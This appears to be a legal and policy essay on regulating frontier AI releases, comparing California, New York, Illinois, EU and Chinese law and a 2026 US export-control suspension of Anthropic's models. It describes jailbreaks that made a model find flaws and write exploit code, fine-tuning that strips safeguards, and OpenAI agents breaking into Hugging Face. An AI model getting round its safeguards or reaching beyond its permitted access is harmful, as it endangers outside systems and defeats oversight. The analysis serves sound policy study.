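Suppose an AI statute lets officials review only catastrophic risk and sets the acceptable level of risk in advance. If "safety" also covered a model's political content, as it does in Chinese reviews, officials would have a say in almost everything about the product. Even under the narrower definition, at least seven of a developer's choices affect both the risk and the business.

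A developer that releases a model's weights gives up some hosting revenue but may attract programmers and weaken competitors. The release also lets users remove the model's safeguards. A safety reviewer could require proof that the model stays within the limit even after skilled testers have tried to remove them. If it does, officials have no safety reason to insist that the developer keep the weights private and host the model itself. They also could not block the release on the grounds that a free model would undercut other companies.

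The number of users affects both revenue and risk. Suppose one user in a million is a capable attacker who makes 100 attempts a year to get past the safeguards, each with a 0.05% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ. Over a year, that is about 5% with a million users (100 attempts) and about 39% with ten million (1,000 attempts). Officials could reasonably accept the smaller release and reject the larger one. But their objection would be to the level of risk, and the developer could bring it back to about 5% while keeping all ten million users if it made the safeguards fail a tenth as often.

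Officials could require every customer for a version of a model with looser safeguards to have a verified identity, secure computers and a legitimate need. They should then accept anyone who meets those conditions, because approving a list of named companies instead would give those companies an advantage over rivals that were just as safe. The limited release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 raised the same issue of who should get a model first. Requiring the same conditions of everyone can still favour large companies, which can more easily afford the security. Officials could reduce that problem by letting a small company use the model through someone else's secure service.

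Many customers want to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards even if the customer means no harm. A reviewer could ask for tests in which experts deliberately use fine-tuning to undo the safeguards. It could also require the developer to screen customers' training data or test each customised model before use. A ban on fine-tuning would be justified only if no such measure kept the risk within the limit. A wish to stop customers from building products that compete with the developer's would not justify one.

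**Release date.** Officials can insist that a developer finish its tests and fix the problems found, so a safety review often affects the release date indirectly. Sometimes the delay itself reduces the risk. If a model is very good at finding security flaws, a month's early access would let maintainers of important software repair many of them before attackers could use the model. That supports a delay for as long as the repairs reasonably take. Delaying release to let competitors catch up or give workers time to retrain might be good policy, but it wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely.

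**Price** is the closest of the seven to a purely commercial choice. A low price lets an attacker make more attempts, but officials can limit the number of attempts per account whatever the price. A minimum price would exclude many honest users and do little to stop a well-funded attacker. If officials fear that a developer selling at a loss will skimp on monitoring, they can require the monitoring without regulating the profit margin. The NRC took a similar view when it repealed its rules on utilities' finances, saying that those finances concerned it only if they affected health and safety. Launch companies do have to show that they can cover the largest loss likely to occur, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*, but this requirement protects possible victims, and an unprofitable launch can still meet it.

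A model that only the developer's staff use can still endanger people outside the company. The staff may accept some danger in working with it, as passengers on a rocket do, but outsiders have not. Thieves could steal the weights, and an agent working for the company can reach other people's systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Officials could demand secure storage, monitoring and limits on what agents can access, but they would have no safety reason to choose the company's research projects unless a project was itself dangerous. A licence that covered only deployment would give officials no say over internal use, even though a developer can profit greatly from a model it never sells.

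### Holding the risk fixed

One way to check whether a review is confined to safety is to hold the risk fixed and change only the commercial facts, such as the price, the competition or the identity of the customers. If the outcome changes, officials are regulating something other than safety. This is an analytical test, not a legal doctrine, and it does not require guessing officials' motives.

The test also works in reverse on the nuclear cases, where a state was supposed to regulate economics but not radiation. California's moratorium passes because it would have ended once the federal government approved a disposal method, whether or not California thought the method was safe. New York's law fails because it banned a radioactive discharge but not a non-radioactive one that would reduce house prices by the same amount. The Massachusetts law does better than New York's because it covers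 industrial waste in general.

With AI, some commercial facts also change the risk. In the earlier example, going from one million users to ten million is a purely commercial change only if the safeguards improve enough to keep the chance of a successful attack at 5%.

Under a standard that weighs benefits against risks, officials cannot review safety without also regulating commercial choices. Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, an expected loss of $250 million. It would bring $400 million in benefits, so it passes. Then, a week before the decision, a competitor releases a similar model, and the benefit the first model would add falls to $200 million. Officials would now have to refuse the first model, although it is no more dangerous than before.

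The developer could reply that its model also adds less risk now that attackers can use the competitor's. If the statutory standard is added risk, officials may consider this without failing the test, because the added risk has changed. But they would have to study the market to do so. They would also treat the first company to release a dangerous capability more strictly than those that followed, and each release would make the next one easier to justify.

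If benefits can affect the outcome of a review, one model could pass while another with the same risk fails. To tell them apart, officials would have to estimate what customers would do with each model, how much that is worth and what else they could buy. Drug reviewers also weigh benefits, but they can ignore the market and look at a drug's effect on a particular disease, whereas a general-purpose model has no short list of uses to examine.

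A standard that requires every safeguard whose benefits exceed its costs also fails to separate safety from commercial choices, though officials need to know less about the market to apply it. Suppose two models are equally dangerous, and preventing customers from fine-tuning either one would reduce its expected harm by $180 million. If one developer would lose $50 million in profits and the other $300 million, only the first would have to stop offering fine-tuning. A fixed ceiling on the probability of disaster would treat both developers alike.

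Passing the test does not prove that officials are honest. When experts disagree widely about a risk, an official who wants to help a company can pick a low estimate. Publishing the estimates would make this harder, because the next developer with a similar model could demand the same treatment.

### Models that seem too useful to refuse

A reviewer who ignores benefits will sometimes block a model that society badly needs. Under a 0.1% ceiling, officials must refuse a model with a 0.2% chance of causing a $20 billion incident, which is an expected harm of $40 million. They must refuse it even if it would help researchers develop treatments worth $50 billion, more than a thousand times the expected harm.

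Some benefits reduce catastrophic risk and therefore belong in a safety review. A model that designs vaccines or finds security flaws for defenders may prevent some disasters while making others more likely, and officials could assess its net effect on risk. Developers would have an incentive to exaggerate such benefits, so officials would need the same quality of evidence for the benefits as for the dangers.

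A legislature can also consider benefits when it sets the ceiling, but it has to do this for a whole class of models without knowing which will be exceptional. Under the launch statute, officials can waive a requirement in an individual case if the waiver is in the public interest and would not jeopardise safety or the other listed interests. They may therefore exempt a valuable launch from an unnecessary rule, but they cannot accept a danger to the public because the launch is valuable.

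The best compromise for most models is probably to set the required level of safety and let the developer choose how to reach it. Suppose the law allows at most a 5% chance per year that an attacker will get past the safeguards. With the same assumptions as before, a developer might consider four plans:

| Plan | Users | Attackers | Failures per attempt | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
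| Existing filters | 10 million | 10 | 0.05% | 39% |
| Smaller release | 1 million | 1 | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Better filters | 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 4.9% |
| Identity checks that exclude nine attackers in ten | 10 million | 1 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

Officials would reject the first plan and accept any of the others. The smaller release would lose most of the sales. Better filters might take months to build and might block more legitimate questions, while identity checks would deter customers who value their privacy. The developer can compare these drawbacks far better than officials can, and it has a strong reason to preserve as much of the model's value as possible. But its interests differ from the public's, and it may prefer a small release to rich customers over a wide release that would do more good but earn less.

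The compromise also requires a way to compare different safeguards. Testers can measure how often a filter fails, but it is hard to count the attackers an identity check deters. Officials may therefore trust filters more, and might make a developer with good identity checks build better filters only because filters are easier to test.

If no plan meets the required level of safety, the developer has none to choose from, and even a very useful model stays off the market. A legislature that objected to this could let a senior elected official override the refusal and publish the reasons. Safety reviewers would then not have to judge the model's value, and voters would know who was responsible if the decision went wrong. But this would go further than nuclear law, which lets a state reject a safe plant for economic reasons but not use those reasons to excuse an unsafe one.

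## What AI laws in force let an authority do

Suppose a large developer finds a 2% chance that its new model will cause a catastrophe. Its own framework allows the release, it publishes the figure truthfully, and it plans to launch tomorrow. Officials read the report and think the company should wait. In California, they could not stop the launch. In the European Union, they could investigate and eventually demand that the company withdraw the model. In China, the company would already have needed their clearance, although their review would mostly have covered matters other than the risk of catastrophe.

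These laws can be compared by asking whether the developer must wait before releasing a model, who judges the residual risk, whether the authority can stop a release, and what test applies if it can.

### California: a duty to publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. No official has to read the report or the summaries before the model is deployed.

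The developer judges the residual risk. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law defines catastrophic risk only to specify what developers must write about. It doesn't limit how much of that risk they may take or require anyone to approve the framework.

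The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes misleading statements, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. For example, if a company's framework ruled out releasing a model whose safeguards failed more than once in 1,000 attacks, and the company released one that failed five times in 1,000, the attorney general would have grounds to sue. But a developer can change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company could therefore raise its limit to ten failures, release the model the same day and justify the change a month later. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the penalty, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

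California's SB 53 does not let the attorney general ask a court to halt a release. The omission looks deliberate, because the same law does allow injunctions against retaliation toward employees who report dangers. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. It can pass these on to other parts of government, but it has no power over the models themselves.

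California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. New York's legislature tried a similar prohibition in 2025.

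### New York: a prohibition and its removal

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

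This power would not have required developers to get approval before releasing a model, and the state would have had to prove its case in court. But a judge who agreed with the attorney general could have forbidden a release that the developer's own protocol allowed. In the opening example, a court would have decided whether a 2% risk was too high.

The bill did not explain what made a risk unreasonable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the prohibition under "strict liability", which usually means that a defendant is liable however careful it was. That label seems too strong, because a court would normally decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing it against something, such as the cost of reducing it or the good the model would do. The judge would have had to make the same kind of estimate as an official applying a benefit test or a mitigation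 test.

The prohibition might also have been weakest where the state needed it most. Harm done by a person using the model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer facing an injunction could have argued that a terrorist attack with a 2% chance of happening was not a probable consequence of its activities. A court might have read the phrase more loosely, but the state would have had to win that argument before it could stop the model.

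Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memorandum, in which she says she is signing "on the basis of this agreement". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the entire original article with one that closely follows SB 53. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

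| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on releases | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Injunctions | The attorney general could seek one | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
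| Who receives the information | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules |

The change removed the state's only legal test for the release itself. Under the final text, the attorney general can sue over missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's framework. If the developer in the opening example has been honest and has followed its framework, the attorney general has no grounds to sue, however dangerous he or she thinks the model is. New York's attorney general also has a general power to ask a court to stop a business that persistently breaks the law. That could help against a developer that kept violating its framework, but the final text does not make it illegal to release a model merely because it is dangerous.

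The amendment also removed the state's power over dangerous internal use. The 2025 text defined "deploy" to include using a model, with exceptions for activities such as training and evaluation, so the prohibition covered use by a developer's own staff. The final definition covers only making a model available to others. For internal use, large developers must send the new office a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months.

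In some ways the final law is broader than the 2025 text. It covers smaller disasters, and it also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final law dropped the language about probable consequences and substantial factors. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The new office can add reporting and publication requirements, so New York may learn more about frontier models than it would have under the 2025 text but have less power to act on them. The office probably could not use its rules to impose a waiting period, because the statute lets developers publish their reports when they release a model.

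Under the final law, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Although the requirement reads like a licence, the office has no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

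### Illinois: an audit of promises

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it provides no way to halt a release. Most of the law repeats the California and New York laws. It requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a model, and from 2027 large developers must file a disclosure statement about their owners and contacts. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

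The new element is an independent audit, which each large developer must hire an outside auditor to carry out every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else it reasonably needs.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether any particular model is safe to release. In the opening example, a competent auditor could find the 2% estimate alarming and still report that the company had substantially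 complied. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes these audits as "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could give the wrong impression of what they cover.

This differs from the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed evaluators would have to judge whether safeguards are adequate and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. An Illinois auditor has no duty to report such a risk. The timing also limits what an audit can prevent. A company could release a model in February and have its yearly audit in November, by which time millions of people might have used the model and the company might have replaced it.

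The audits should still make the state's existing power more useful. To penalise a developer for breaking its framework, an attorney general has to find out that it did. Outsiders can rarely tell from a published summary, but an auditor with access to the test records can. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and the report must explain any material deviation from the law. However, the developer can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from both the published report and the copy that officials may request. The state therefore depends on an auditor whom the developer chose and paid, and who has seen more than the state has.

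All three state laws could also turn out to be temporary, since some of the federal bills of 2026 would displace them.

### The European Union: from evaluation to recall

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. But two of its articles, both easy to misread, set out how the European Commission can act against a model.

The process would normally begin with an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, it can then evaluate a model only to check whether the provider (the Act's word for the developer) is complying with the law or to investigate systemic risks. The first ground applies if the documents it has already obtained are not enough to judge compliance, and the second applies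 particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

The AI Office may then open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. This optional stage is close to supervisory review, because the provider proposes the remedy.

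Under European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may also "request" three kinds of measure:

1. Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU.
2. Measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level.
3. Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

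Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with its request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding access to the model during an evaluation.

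Article 93 oddly sets the vaguest test for the strongest measure. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has produced a substantiated concern. A request for restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", the general condition for every measure under the article. Read literally, this would let the Commission demand a recall without having evaluated the model. Doing so would be unwise, because EU institutions have to act proportionately and the Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions. In practice, the Commission would probably want both an evaluation and evidence that milder measures would not work. Article 93 could have required both with one more clause, but it leaves the matter to general principles of law.

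The Act also covers more kinds of risk than the US laws do. Its definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, if they can spread at scale. A model that encouraged discrimination against millions of job applicants might qualify even if it caused no deaths. This gives the Commission more reasons to intervene in what a developer would consider its product design, though each reason must still concern harm and not price or competition.

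Before a regulator steps in, the provider makes its own decision about the risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that providers can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act, has a safety chapter for the most advanced models. A company that signs it sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, applies them to each model, and commits to going ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

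Like SB 53, the Code lets companies write their own criteria, but the AI Act itself requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider could therefore follow its own criteria and still break the law if they were too loose. In the opening example, the Commission could evaluate the model after the company had judged the residual risk, conclude that the safeguards were inadequate and request better ones.

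The Commission would bear the burden of proof. If the science were too unsettled to show whether the model was dangerous, the Commission might have a serious concern but struggle to substantiate it. US drug regulators, by contrast, can refuse to approve a drug for lack of information.

Providers have to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission may learn of a model before its release. The words "restrict the making available on the market" could also cover a model that is not yet on sale. But the provider does not have to postpone its launch during an evaluation, and the Commission would have to work unusually fast to finish one before then. Its powers therefore work mainly as stop orders after release, and they cannot remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

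The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. A Commission regulation sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. The Digital Omnibus, which amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 93. In the first four months the Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model under Article 93, so it is too early to know how much evidence it will require before acting. The first case may well end in binding commitments, which would spare both sides a lawsuit.

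### China: a filing that works as approval

China's system grew out of a register of algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, begins with regulations on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. They required services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023 a second set of regulations extended the filing duty to synthetic text, images, voices and video. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, applied both duties to chatbots and similar services for the public in mainland China.

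Formally, a filing under Chinese law is a notification, not a licence. Government departments cannot create a new kind of licence through their own regulations, and the Interim Measures are regulations of this kind. The 2022 rules let a company file up to ten working days after its service had started, but regulators expect a company offering generative AI to complete the filing before it opens the service to the public. The company assesses its own model and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials can test the model themselves and ask for changes before they accept the filing.

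Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, offered its chatbot Ernie Bot only to a limited group of users until regulators cleared it. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August 2023. Whatever the procedure is called, it gives officials an approval power, because a service stays closed to the public until they are satisfied. The Interim Measures set no deadline for them to respond.

The criteria are largely political. The Interim Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. They also deal with discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. In 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that turned these principles into tests, and a national standard succeeded it in November 2025.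 The 2024 document listed 31 risks and set pass marks for a company's assessment of its model:

- At least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

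The third test stops a company from passing the second with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

These pass marks do little to restrain officials. Even with a 90% threshold, someone has to judge whether an answer about Chinese history is acceptable. Unlike US drug law, the Interim Measures contain no closed list of grounds for refusing a filing. An official who disliked a product could probably find an answer to object to in any large model.

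The tests also cover a different danger than the US state laws do. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to longer-term risks, including help with making biological and chemical weapons, but set no pass mark for them. A model could score well on political questions and still help a novice make a pathogen. If the developer in the opening example applied in China, officials could refuse to allow the service to launch because of the 2% risk, but the published tests might not reveal it to them.

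By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the process, 446 of them in that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had gone through a simpler local registration, which is open to products that use a model someone else has already filed. The CAC announced 48 more services and 46 more applications in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). It added 72 services and 49 applications for March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 applications.

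These totals show that approval is attainable, but they are a poor measure of how strict the officials are. They leave out companies that gave up or are still waiting, and they don't show which companies changed their models to get through. The pace has been fairly steady, at about 37 services a month in 2025 and 30 a month in early 2026. The local route helps because officials do not have to repeat the full review for every product built on the same model.

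The Interim Measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. Such a model needs no filing, however capable it is. Once a service is open to the public, regulators can order the provider to correct violations, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious.

### The four questions compared

By its own terms, the version of RAISE that the legislature passed in 2025 took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it. Eight days after it took effect, she signed an amendment that replaced its text and postponed the law to 2027. The 2025 version is the only state text in the table with a legal test for releasing a model.

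| Law | Must the developer wait? | Who judges the residual risk? | Can the authority stop a release? | On what test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, it only has to publish a report by the time of release | The developer | No | None for the release; penalties for missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents and breaches of its own framework |
| New York, RAISE as passed in 2025 | No, but it had to publish a safety protocol first | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sued | Yes, through a court injunction | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" |
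| New York, final RAISE (from 2027) | Only to file a statement about its owners and contacts | The developer | No | None for the release; penalties as in California, but higher for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027, audits from 2028) | Only to file a similar statement | The developer; an auditor checks compliance | No | None for the release; penalties as in New York, and for failing to have an audit |
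| EU, AI Act | No | The developer, then the Commission | Yes, by requesting a restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | "Necessary and appropriate"; for risk reduction, also a "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation |
| China, Interim Measures | Yes, for services to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Officials, after the company's own assessment | Yes, by withholding clearance or suspending the service | Mainly rules on content, including political content, with no closed list of grounds |

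## Control of releases without a licensing law: the United States in 2026

No American AI law in force in 2026 lets an official stop the release of a model. But in June the federal government used export controls to force a model off the market, and two weeks later it persuaded another company to hold back a model. Both actions followed a presidential order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

### The order of 2 June

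Companies were already letting the government test their models before release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The pressure to do more came largely from Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding software flaws.

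President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order did not specify what would happen if the government found a problem.

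The order's text is narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later described. One clause provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance, and another preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order therefore created no licensing requirement, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls to similar effect.

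### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their successors, they were the same underlying model with different safeguards, Fable for the public and Mythos for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence "until further notice" to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

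Americans were formally allowed to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), had 90 minutes to comply, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish its reasons, so most of the known facts come from Anthropic and from officials' later remarks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

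Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because even strong safeguards may be inadequate for a very dangerous model. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell how strong the safeguards needed to be.

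An unnamed official gave Axios a different reason, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The two reasons call for different remedies, because a developer can improve weak safeguards and relaunch but can only wait while the government repairs its own systems. Anthropic could not tell from the letter which problem it was supposed to solve.

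Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that treating a narrow jailbreak as sufficient grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

That argument works well against a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, but less well against a rule that considers what the jailbreak makes possible. A bypass that unlocked everything Mythos can do would be much more serious than one that unlocked a task any cheap model can perform. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks partly on this basis, by how much capability they add beyond what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon jailbreak would score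 low on added capability. But Lutnick had stated no standard, so nobody could tell whether he had applied one that was impossible to meet or applied a reasonable one to the wrong facts.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex listed the partners. Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the concern was anonymous users. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

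By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless requests in ordinary programming. The company promised the government early access to important future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which could cover far more than a jailbreak.

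### Is using a model from abroad an export?

US export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners in other ways. The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Before the Anthropic directive, they had never covered every foreigner in the world.

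Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- A regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

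The first provision partly fits the facts, because a foreign intelligence service would plainly want a model that finds unknown security flaws. But it is hard to see how the provision could justify a ban on users in Canada or Japan. The second provision has no list of countries, but using it may require a set procedure. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary.

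The larger dispute is over what counts as an "export". When a lawyer in Toronto puts a question to Fable 5, the model's weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown notes that BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

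Under a separate rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule applies only if there is an actual release, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as one, since the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

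The Commerce Department's best reply may be that chat access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay answers by comparing chats to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, so the essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a controlled release either. The government has a stronger case over Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights.

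Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government's legal position, calling the authority plausible and the facts murky in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. On this theory, sending a foreign user instructions for making such an item could be an export even if no weights are transferred. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, so it also covered answers without that information, like help with a tax return.

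Legion, a legal technology company that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. Anthropic did not sue. It had good reason to negotiate, because it was losing sales every day and would need the department's goodwill for later models. Fable 5.1 followed in September, so Fable 5 was shut down for roughly a fifth of its time as the company's newest public model. A developer in that position might accept a condition it believes is unlawful, because even a quick court victory could come too late to help much.

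Export law is also an odd tool for controlling releases, whatever courts decide about its reach. It regulates users by nationality, though an American criminal could misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign criminal could. Lutnick's order protected the public from American attackers only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. If Anthropic becomes able to identify users' nationality reliably, a similar future order might cut off foreigners and leave the model available to every American.

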